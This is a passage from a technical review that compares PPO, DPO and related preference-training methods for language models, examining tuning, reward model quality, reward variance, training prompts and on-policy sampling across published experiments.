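Iterative DPO trains in rounds on the model's own responses, with new labels. With the same model, problems and rewards, it scores 16 points higher than untuned PPO on introductory problems but 10 points lower than tuned PPO. A researcher who tested only untuned PPO would have concluded that iterative DPO was better.

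On HH-RLHF, by contrast, even untuned PPO beats both versions of DPO, and the three techniques together add only 0.012. How much tuning helps depends on the task. It may help more in programming because the reward is coarse, with 10 for a program that passes every test and zero for any other.

Xu and colleagues say large batches help most, but in their table advantage normalisation brings a much larger gain on introductory problems, 20.1 points against 4.2. They added the techniques in a fixed order, so neither figure isolates the effect of one technique, and large batches might have done more if they had been added first.

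Of the three techniques, Ivison and colleagues use only advantage normalisation in their PPO runs. Their batch size is 64 and their reference model is fixed, so their PPO might have room to improve, although they saw no gain when they tried larger batches.

The strength of the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the reference model, can also change the ranking. Doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers tuned PPO on HH-RLHF from 0.718 to 0.629, which is still above DPO but well below iterative DPO. Removing the penalty lowers PPO only from 0.718 to 0.705. DPO reaches at most 0.611 at the three values of $\beta$ that Xu and colleagues tried, so PPO keeps nearly 90% of its lead without any explicit penalty.

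That is evidence against better regularisation as the main explanation on this task, but it is not conclusive, because PPO's clipping rule still limits each update and a reward model used as the evaluator may fail to detect the damage that drift causes. A toy experiment in the same paper supports the regularisation explanation. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

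### DPO needs tuning too

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) concludes from these two studies that PPO can outperform DPO when properly tuned. DPO should be properly tuned too, but Xu and colleagues gave its tuning less attention. They swept DPO's batch size and tried $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with a reported learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Ivison and colleagues searched more widely and found that DPO worked best with $\beta$ at 0.01, below that range.

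The best setting also changes with the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that its models needed much higher learning rates than those in an earlier recipe for Llama 3.1. The best of the five rates tried for DPO was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, four times the rate that Ivison and colleagues used. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) sweeps the learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size for both offline and online DPO.

Xu and colleagues also trained PPO for more epochs than DPO, five versus two on dialogue and 16 versus one on programming, where DPO had started to get worse. For PPO, they kept whichever of the many checkpoints did best on a validation set, which gives it some protection against getting worse late in training.

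DPO's result on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, seems to reflect a failed training run more than a fair comparison with PPO. Each model writes 1,000 programs per problem and submits ten. The SFT model solves 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. The DPO model was writing meaningless code after one epoch. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than its own, so the cause could be the unfamiliar programs, the settings or both.

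The results on dialogue are less extreme. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare PPO and DPO responses to 100 prompts, and it preferred PPO on 42 and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. A sign test excluding ties gives a p-value of about 0.2. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36 to 28. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45 to 29 over DPO and by 38 to 33 over iterative DPO, but they agreed with GPT-4 only about 60% of the time.

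### What "same data" leaves unmatched

*Tulu 3* (2024) sets up its controlled comparison as Ivison and colleagues did, training the reward model on the DPO preference data and running PPO on the same prompts. In both studies, the training data for the two algorithms differ once PPO starts generating responses. In the earlier study's UltraFeedback run, PPO generates one response to each prompt, so the policy learns from about 61,000 scored responses that DPO does not use.

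Iterative DPO removes part of this difference. It works like online DPO but in long rounds. In each round, a reward model labels a whole set of new responses before training begins, and the trained model becomes the reference model for the next round.

Besides the loss and the value network, two differences from PPO remain. The responses become stale as the policy changes within each round. Also, a preference pair records only which response is better, while PPO uses the score itself.

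On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO closes 63% of the gap between DPO and tuned PPO. Iterative DPO uses fresher responses, but it also replaces the original labels with those of a reward model, so stale responses may not account for the whole 63%. The remaining 37% could come from how fresh the responses are, the loss or unequal tuning. Later experiments that keep the loss fixed and change only the responses can separate some of these causes.

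The programming experiments remove another confound, the learned reward model, by using test cases to decide whether a program is correct. PPO receives the test result as its reward. For iterative DPO, the starting model writes five programs per problem, and the same tests label them. Since both methods rely on the same nearly perfect labeller, PPO's lead on APPS can't be explained by better labels or by a reward model that generalises better.

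Sampling remains a possible cause. When none of the five programs is correct, Xu and colleagues use a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. On the hardest problems, DPO therefore learns from a program the model did not write, while PPO learns only from the model's own attempts. The result is also weaker evidence about ordinary preference training, where the reward comes from a model whose mistakes PPO can exploit rather than from accurate tests.

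PPO's success on APPS also depends on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, tuned PPO solves 29.4% of introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for the SFT model and 20.9% for iterative DPO. With 13 billion parameters, PPO solves 36.4%, the SFT model 33.7% and iterative DPO 33.0%. PPO improves relative to the SFT model as size increases, but its lead over iterative DPO shrinks from 8.5 to 3.4 percentage points between these two sizes.

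### When the starting model does not fit the data

Another mismatch is between the preference data and the model trained on them. Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, which has labels for both helpfulness and safety. In each pair, they preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, then repeated the preference training after another round of SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF.

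| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Further SFT raises DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points and PPO's by only 0.1. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is more sensitive to a mismatch between model and data, but PPO's safety rate had almost no room to improve. Helpfulness has no such ceiling, and further SFT improves it about equally for both, by 2.6 for DPO and 2.8 for PPO.

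Their APPS results are stronger evidence. With the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, DPO solves an average of 0.24% of problems when it starts from the model without SFT and 12.8% when it starts from the SFT model. PPO solves 13.8% without SFT and 15.1% with it. The starting model affects PPO far less, even though PPO's scores are nowhere near a ceiling.

After two rounds of new responses and labels, iterative DPO matches PPO's safety rate, but most of the large gap in helpfulness remains. Averaging the two measures would hide this difference.

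Cleaning the preference data also partly helps DPO. After the further SFT, removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised its safety rate to 80.8% and its helpfulness to 2.46. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised safety to 95.8% but cut helpfulness to −2.86, because the model could learn only about safety from the remaining pairs. With the same two filters, the PPO model's helpfulness fell to −8.04, and the model often refused to answer.

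The paper's main SafeRLHF comparison uses different SFT and data filtering for DPO and PPO. Its DPO figures are identical to those from the run with further SFT and both filters, and its PPO figures to those from the run without further SFT or filtering. PPO's lead in helpfulness there, 1.69 to −2.86, partly reflects the filtering. When only the unsafe pairs are removed, PPO still leads by 5.88 to 2.46 in helpfulness and by 92.6% to 80.8% in safety.

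Both algorithms scored lower when trained on a narrower range of data. When Xu and colleagues used only the helpful-base subset of HH-RLHF, PPO scored 0.602 and DPO scored 0.544, barely above the SFT model's 0.532. PPO's lead was almost half smaller than on the full dataset, and PPO trained on the subset scored slightly below DPO trained on the full dataset.

### Results from 2025

PPO's lead does not appear in every later comparison. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO and DPO on three Chinese preference datasets, using five base models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, each with two kinds of SFT, for 30 pairs of runs. On the Chinese benchmark AlignBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, PPO scores higher than DPO in 12 pairs and lower in 18. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, PPO scores higher in 14 pairs and lower in 15, with one tie.

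The average difference is also close to zero, with PPO scoring 0.11 points lower than DPO when GPT-4o is the judge and 0.01 higher when DeepSeek-V3 is. The difference for the same pair sometimes varies substantially between judges. For one Llama 3.1 8B model, PPO scores 0.89 points lower than DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, but only 0.23 lower with DeepSeek-V3.

In this comparison, however, PPO and DPO learn from different preference labels. Jin and colleagues split each dataset in half. They trained PPO's reward model on the labels in the first half, then trained DPO on the labels in the second half and PPO on the prompts from that second half. Both algorithms therefore learn from the same amount of labelled data.

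The split could hurt PPO most on small datasets. The smallest, Chinese-DPO-Pairs, has 10,735 pairs, which leaves roughly 5,400 for the reward model. GPT-4o's scores fit this explanation, since PPO trails by 0.24 points on the smallest dataset and is level on the largest. DeepSeek-V3's scores don't fit it, because PPO is level on the smallest and trails by 0.05 points on the largest. The study weakens the case for a general PPO lead, although it does not overturn the earlier results.

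Some developers now use DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model with the same number of steps from that model after DPO. The rewards came from checking answers, such as whether a maths solution was correct. Starting from the DPO model gave consistently better results, though the SFT model came close on tasks such as AIME 2025, a maths competition. Each run used prompts filtered for its own starting model, so the training prompts differed too. The experiment supports using DPO before reinforcement learning, but it does not show which method learns more from the same preference pairs.

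## Changing only the reward model or the training prompts

PPO may outperform DPO because a separate reward model ranks unfamiliar responses well. If so, a better reward model should widen the lead. Ivison and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, where PPO averaged 62.2 and DPO 61.0. They trained three more reward models and ran PPO with each, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model and using the same prompts.

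The four reward models differ in size and training data. Two have 13 billion parameters (13B) and two have 70 billion (70B), and all started from Tülu 2 models. One of each size was trained on UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs, and the other on a mixture of 259,851 pairs that adds Nectar, HH-RLHF, StackExchange, HelpSteer and the maths dataset PRM800k.

Ivison and colleagues also tested the reward models in two ways without training a policy. The first was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the response known to be better above the other response in a pair. The second was best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 responses to each question and the reward model selects one as the answer. All four reward models selected from the same responses.

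| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT model) | – | – | 46.0 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

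GSM8K is a set of maths word problems. The best-of-16 gains are averages over the eight benchmarks that need longer answers, while the last column covers all 11. (Recalculating the gains from the paper's benchmark scores gives about 10 and 8.5 for the two 70B models.)

The four reward models' RewardBench scores span 18.8 points and their best-of-16 gains differ by a factor of nearly two, but the average scores of the policies trained with them differ by at most 1.2 points. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst of the four policies, and the one with the lowest score produced the second best.

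All four policies still beat DPO, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The two mixture runs have the smaller leads, although their reward models were trained on over four times as much labelled data as DPO was. PPO's lead on UltraFeedback therefore doesn't depend on an unusually accurate reward model. It could still depend on having a separate reward model, since every run had one.

PPO itself also varied between these runs. Those with a 70B reward model used a KL penalty $\beta$ of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, because larger reward models worked better with a weaker penalty. The value network changed with the reward model, since it starts as a copy of it. PPO also used the reward models' scores without putting them on a common scale. If one model's scores spread twice as widely as another's, the same $\beta$ restrains the policy half as much relative to the reward. Normalising the advantages does not correct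 this, because the score and the penalty have already been added together by then. Ivison and colleagues report that their PPO runs worked well despite such differences in scale.

*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which four runs share their prompts, starting policy, settings and generation budget. The reward model ranks the $K$ responses to each prompt in a tournament, and the response in place $\rho$ earns

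$$r = 1 - \frac{\rho - 1}{K - 1}$$

The highest-ranked response always gets a reward of 1 and the lowest-ranked gets 0, whichever reward model ranks them. The runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares responses to the same prompt with one another and needs no value network, so only the reward model differs.

### How a much better scorer can leave the policy almost unchanged

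Part of the explanation is what RewardBench measures. At 13 billion parameters, the mixture reward model scores 18.8 points higher than the UltraFeedback one, but about two-thirds of that gain comes from the safety and basic chat sections, including 7.5 points from safety alone. The SFT model already scored 91.8 on the safety benchmarks used to evaluate the policy, so a reward model that judged safety better had little room to raise that score.

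Best-of-16 sampling is closer to PPO because the reward model scores responses from the same SFT model, but it also uses the reward model at test time. Suppose the policy solves a problem in 25% of its attempts. With a scorer that always identifies a correct solution, best-of-16 sampling succeeds about 99% of the time, because only one of the 16 attempts has to be correct. After PPO, the policy has to solve the problem in one attempt without the scorer, and training may have raised its success rate to only 35%.

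A better reward model may do little to improve the policy. On Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, replacing the 13B UltraFeedback reward model with the 70B one raises the best-of-16 score from 50.0 to 59.9, but the averages that Ivison and colleagues report imply that the score after PPO falls slightly, from about 51.0 to 49.8.

Averaging also makes some of the improvement look smaller. GSM8K makes up half of one of the six categories, so a five-point gain there adds only 0.4 to the overall average. That accounts for most of the 0.6-point difference between the policies trained with the two UltraFeedback reward models.

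### Training depends on the gaps between scores

Best-of-N sampling needs only the ranking of the responses. PPO also uses the distances between their scores, and a reward model can rank every response correctly while giving nearly the same score to all those the policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy:

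$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

For example, suppose a prompt has four possible responses: terrible, adequate, good and brilliant. The policy generates the adequate and good responses equally often and almost never generates the others. One reward model scores the four at −1, 0, 0.02 and 1, and another scores them at −1, −0.4, 0.4 and 1. Both models rank the responses perfectly and their scores span the same range, but the reward variance is 0.0001 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

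Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. In the example, this minimum time is about 12 times as long with the first reward model, other things being equal. The slowdown also applies to the true reward that the reward model stands in for, so perfect accuracy doesn't prevent it.

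They tested this by training policies with RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. The starting policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, provided the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM. The training sets differed in the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy itself. The remaining prompts used UltraFeedback's responses.

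Raising that share from zero to 100% doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses rose from 58.7% to 66.0%, but its accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. Reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses and low accuracy on the policy's worked poorly for training the policy, so a benchmark built from other models' responses could favour the wrong reward model.

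Razin and colleagues also compressed the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The resulting model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.111, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For about the first two epochs, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the policy began to exploit the models' errors.

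After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed model, which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so it isn't evidence that accuracy does harm. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy rise together, so comparing those models cannot show which matters more. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

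Low score variance could explain why Ivison and colleagues' better reward models helped so little, but the paper does not report that variance.

### The effect of size depends on the data

The four GSM8K scores after PPO show a possible interaction between the reward model's size and its training data:

| Reward model | UltraFeedback | Mixture | Effect of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 53.0 | 51.0 | −2.0 |
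| 70B | 58.0 | 51.5 | −6.5 |
| Effect of size | +5.0 | +0.5 | |

A larger reward model adds 5.0 points with UltraFeedback data and 0.5 with the mixture. If the effects of size and data were additive, the 70B mixture model would lead to a score of 53.0 + 5.0 − 2.0 = 56.0. The actual score is 51.5, and the 4.5-point difference is the interaction between size and data. Because the effect of size depends on the data, the average effect of 2.75 points describes neither case.

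The interaction does not appear in best-of-16 sampling. Both 13B models score 60.5 on GSM8K, the 70B UltraFeedback model 67.0 and the 70B mixture model 67.5, so the larger size adds 6.5 points with UltraFeedback and 7.0 with the mixture. The 70B mixture model is just as good as the 70B UltraFeedback model at picking out correct answers from the SFT model, so its 6.5-point loss arose during PPO.

On AlpacaEval 2, the interaction is reversed. Using a larger reward model adds 0.6 points with UltraFeedback and 5.9 with the mixture. The 70B mixture model had the lowest best-of-16 score of the four reward models on this benchmark (19.0), but PPO with that model produced the highest score (31.6).

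One possible reason is that this reward model pushed the policy further from its starting point. Ivison and colleagues found that weakening the KL penalty or training for longer raises AlpacaEval 2 scores but lowers GSM8K scores. If the 70B mixture model's rewards vary more than the 70B UltraFeedback model's, the same $\beta$ would restrain its policy less and produce this pattern. Putting both models' rewards on a common scale before PPO would test this explanation.

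The GSM8K differences may also be due to chance. Ivison and colleagues extend the evaluation from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which uses 200 randomly chosen GSM8K questions. Their own GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, so they probably used 200 questions as well. The standard error of a single score near 53% would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

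The interaction combines four such scores, so its standard error would be about 7 points if they were independent. Using the same questions for all four policies reduces this error, but probably not enough to distinguish 4.5 points from noise, so the scores are more useful as an illustration of how an interaction works than as evidence of one.

### Which prompts the policy practises on

PPO and DPO used the same prompts in the earlier comparison on five datasets, so PPO's ability to use unlabelled prompts can't explain its lead there. Unlabelled prompts could give PPO a further advantage, and Ivison and colleagues tested this with the same four reward models.

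They first tried to improve the policy's maths by running PPO on 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts, on maths prompts from several datasets, or on questions from the GSM8K training set. With either 70B reward model, training on the GSM8K questions brought large gains. The best policy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model and 58% for the best policy trained on the full set of UltraFeedback prompts.

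The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with both kinds of maths prompt than with UltraFeedback prompts. The 13B mixture and 70B UltraFeedback models also worked poorly with the general maths prompts. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these reward models generalise badly to prompts unlike those in their training data. New prompts can therefore help only if the reward model can score the answers to them accurately.

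The gain from training on GSM8K questions doesn't show that the policy became better at maths in general, because those questions match the test in subject, difficulty and style.

Ivison and colleagues then tried a broader change, using a language model to find 20,000 maths and 20,000 coding prompts in UltraFeedback and two collections of user conversations. They added these to the UltraFeedback prompts and randomly cut the pool back to 60,908 to keep the amount of training the same.

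| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback → mixed prompts | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

The average score fell with every reward model when new prompts were added, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The four changes on GSM8K average zero, while coding scores fell by an average of 0.75 points. The new prompts displaced others because the pool stayed the same size, but training on all the prompts without reducing the pool brought no improvement either. UltraFeedback already contains varied prompts, including maths and coding, which may be why adding more had little effect.

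The worst result came when Ivison and colleagues repeated the experiment starting from a different model, Llama 3 8B, with a 70B UltraFeedback reward model. The average fell from 65.8 with UltraFeedback prompts to 58.9 with the mixed prompts, below both DPO's 64.1 and the SFT model's 61.3. Reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6 and truthfulness from 72.8 to 62.4. Coding also fell, from 55.0 to 48.2, although the mixed prompts included extra coding problems.

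The same change of prompts lowered the Llama 2 policy's score by only 0.4 points with a reward model of the same size, trained on the same data. Llama 3 may have been more sensitive to the new prompts, or its larger drop may have come from one unstable run. Ivison and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for both models, and they had seen PPO training collapse in some longer runs. Repeating the run with other seeds would distinguish between the two explanations.

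### Predicting which reward model will train a good policy

Four reward models are too few to judge whether a benchmark predicts the quality of the trained policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared many more in *RewardBench 2*. In most sections of their benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four.

They first scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and used each for best-of-16 sampling. The benchmark scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) likewise found that reward models with higher scores on its own benchmark gave larger best-of-N gains in coding and maths. These experiments used the reward models only to select answers and did not change the policy.

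Malik and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The SFT model, Tülu 3 8B, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and DPO on the reward models' preference data reached 60.3. Very weak reward models produced poor policies. But among the reward models that suited the policy, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results, roughly level with DPO.

The best PPO policy beat DPO, but Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several hyperparameter settings for each PPO run, which favours PPO. Their results suggest that PPO needs only an adequate reward model to match DPO, and that a higher reward model benchmark score alone does not reliably make PPO better than DPO.

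Some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu model, although both families descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Results also fell when the reward model was trained only on the Skywork preference data and PPO used Tülu prompts. Weakening the KL penalty in the runs with mismatched starting models did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model.

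The four reward models Ivison and colleagues used all came from the same family as the policy and may have been in the range where results level off. That would explain why the models' RewardBench scores mattered so little.

Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised the reward being optimized the most, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model's accuracy was low.

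*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. The researchers used PPO to train T5 language models to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points. For relevance, accuracy ranged from 49% after two steps to 69% after as many as 2,852.

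This design changes more than accuracy, since longer training can also make a reward model's scores more extreme. Chen and colleagues stopped PPO whenever the policy's KL divergence passed a threshold, so a policy that moved faster under one reward model may also have trained for fewer steps. They also used reward models as judges. These judges had accuracies of 70% to 78%, hardly better than the best of the reward models under test, so an apparent drop in the policy's quality could be a judging error.

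Several experiments from 2026 use generative reward models, language models that write a verdict on a pair of responses instead of giving each a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used such models to label pairs for online DPO in creative writing. A judge with 32 billion parameters provided the labels for training smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and also evaluated the trained policies.

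Some judges were trained by reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict, and others were trained by imitation to answer at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the 32-billion-parameter judge more often, but policies trained with the answer-only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judges and policies had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 on the paper's Elo scale, a rating computed from pairwise wins. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the last matched checkpoint.

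Judge size mattered more here than it did for Ivison and colleagues. Larger answer-only judges kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy, even when they were bigger than the policy. But the smaller judges had been trained to imitate the final evaluator, so a larger judge may have helped only by matching the evaluator's preferences more closely. The evaluator was also an answer-only model, which might favour policies trained with judges of that kind. A limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

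*R-Align* (2026) proposes a better predictor of how useful a generative reward model will be for training. The share of correct verdicts was only weakly correlated with the performance of the trained policies. A score that also counts whether the model's reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.947 on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. This result is plausible because a reward model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as a preference for longer answers, but it comes from the paper that proposes the score.

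Changing the reward model can still make a large difference to the trained policy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter reward models, one trained with written human feedback and the other on verdicts alone. After 100 steps of GRPO on the same prompts, the policy trained with the first reward model did better on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, by an average of 12.92% across four AI judges. It also wrote shorter responses, so the judges weren't simply favouring length. On AlpacaEval 2, the two 70B reward models of Ivison and colleagues led to scores 4.9 points apart, but that benchmark makes up only one-eighteenth of their overall average.

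## Changing only where the responses come from

A more accurate reward model often improves a PPO policy only slightly, so PPO's advantage may depend more on which responses are scored than on how accurately. Tang and colleagues tested this by comparing offline and online training with the same loss, starting model and set of labelled pairs.

### The loss and the simulated labeller

The loss is IPO (identity preference optimization), a close relative of DPO. Both depend on a margin $\Delta_\theta$, the rise in the preferred response's log-probability since training began minus the rise in the rejected one's. IPO gives this margin a target:

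$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target is 5. In the earlier example of the sky prompt, response A gained 2 and response B lost 1, so the margin is 3 and the loss is 4, down from 25 at the start. If the margin overshot to 7, the loss would be 4 again and training would pull it back. DPO has no target and keeps widening the margin, though with ever weaker pushes. (The main text of the paper prints the target as $\beta/2$. Its appendix implies $1/(2\beta)$, and only that version makes a larger $\beta$ hold the policy closer to the SFT model, as the paper says it does.)

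The preference data covered four tasks: summarisation from OpenAI, helpfulness and harmlessness from Anthropic, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model was trained on the original labels and then used to relabel every pair. From then on, its preferences served as the ground truth.

In the offline arm, a 770-million-parameter policy was trained on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, a proxy preference model of the same size was first trained on those pairs. It then labelled two responses per prompt sampled from the policy, as in online DPO but with the IPO loss. Both arms therefore used the gold model's labels only through the same fixed pairs.

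A gold model can easily score any number of new responses, so researchers can use it to detect when a policy's proxy score keeps rising while its true quality falls. However, the gold and proxy models are both T5 models, so they may make the same mistakes where human judges would not.

### Why compare at equal KL divergence?

Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate of many checkpoints against their KL divergence from the SFT model, which they used to measure how far training had moved the policy. A single win rate for each arm could mislead, because one policy may have trained too little and the other too much. Training both for the same number of steps doesn't solve this, since a higher learning rate or a smaller $\beta$ moves the policy further per step.

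Both the simulation and the plot come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs for proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained policies against the proxies with PPO. The gold score first rose and then fell, and a simple formula fitted the curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

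The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and falls back to its starting level at about 55. This decline, called over-optimisation, happens because further training makes the policy produce more responses that the proxy overrates.

Offline training can over-optimise even though it has no proxy reward model, because a finite set of pairs is also an imperfect measure of true preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to results from methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

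Tang and colleagues found this rise and fall in both arms. The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence, and they peaked higher on all four tasks. The difference in peaks was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. In their experiments, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, and they note that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward. Tang and colleagues' two arms share a loss, which makes the comparison fairer, but training on fixed pairs may still cause more of such drift. The higher peak is the more reliable result because it doesn't depend on how quickly each arm's KL divergence grows.

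The tuning was also unequal, with offline training getting a sweep over three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two run lengths, while all online runs used one configuration. This favours offline training, so the sweep probably doesn't explain online training's lead. But the online configuration came partly from earlier work, where it had been tuned extensively on summarisation, one of the two tasks with the largest gap.

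### The same data in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap, starting with wider data coverage. They trained an online policy for 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each and saved all 128,000 pairs, with the proxy's labels, as an offline dataset.

If a new policy starts from the same SFT model and trains on these batches in their original order, every update should repeat the online run. In practice, the training statistics matched to within about 0.1% for most of the run. They drifted slightly further apart towards the end because of numerical noise in the hardware, but the two policies performed about equally well. Training on saved responses is therefore harmless in itself, as long as the new policy trains on each batch at the same point in training as the original policy did.

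Tang and colleagues then shuffled the saved data, keeping the same prompts, responses and labels. Most of the online advantage disappeared. Overall, the policies trained on the shuffled data did little better than those trained on the original fixed pairs, even with a choice of several learning rates and values of $\beta$.

Wider coverage therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Better labels cannot explain it either, because the shuffled dataset contains every label the proxy gave during the online run. The loss from shuffling is related to when the policy saw each pair.

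Chatbot Arena was an exception, with shuffled data coming much closer to online performance, so coverage may explain most of the gap there. On the tasks where full shuffling did harm, performance stayed level as the amount of shuffling increased, then dropped. This suggests that responses can be slightly out of date without hurting performance much, so new ones could be generated less often.

The idea of replaying one learner's data to another comes from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), which paired two agents on Atari games. The active agent played, and both learned from its experience, in identical batches and in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well, although the same data had been enough for the active one. When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the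 gap between the agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

The two studies break the link between learner and data in different ways. Ostrovski and colleagues' agents saw the data in the same order but started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues kept the starting weights the same and shuffled the data, a step they added themselves. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses both kinds of learner: a "tandem" agent that receives the data in its original order and a "passive" agent that samples at random from the complete record.

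The Atari result suggests that training on data in a good order is not enough unless the learner generates some of the data itself. But this may not carry over to language models. The Atari agents estimate the value of every possible action, including those rare in the data. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to errors in these estimates, and IPO does not estimate action values.

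### What else does shuffling change?

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is essential. Shuffling does make the responses less fresh, but it also changes two other things.

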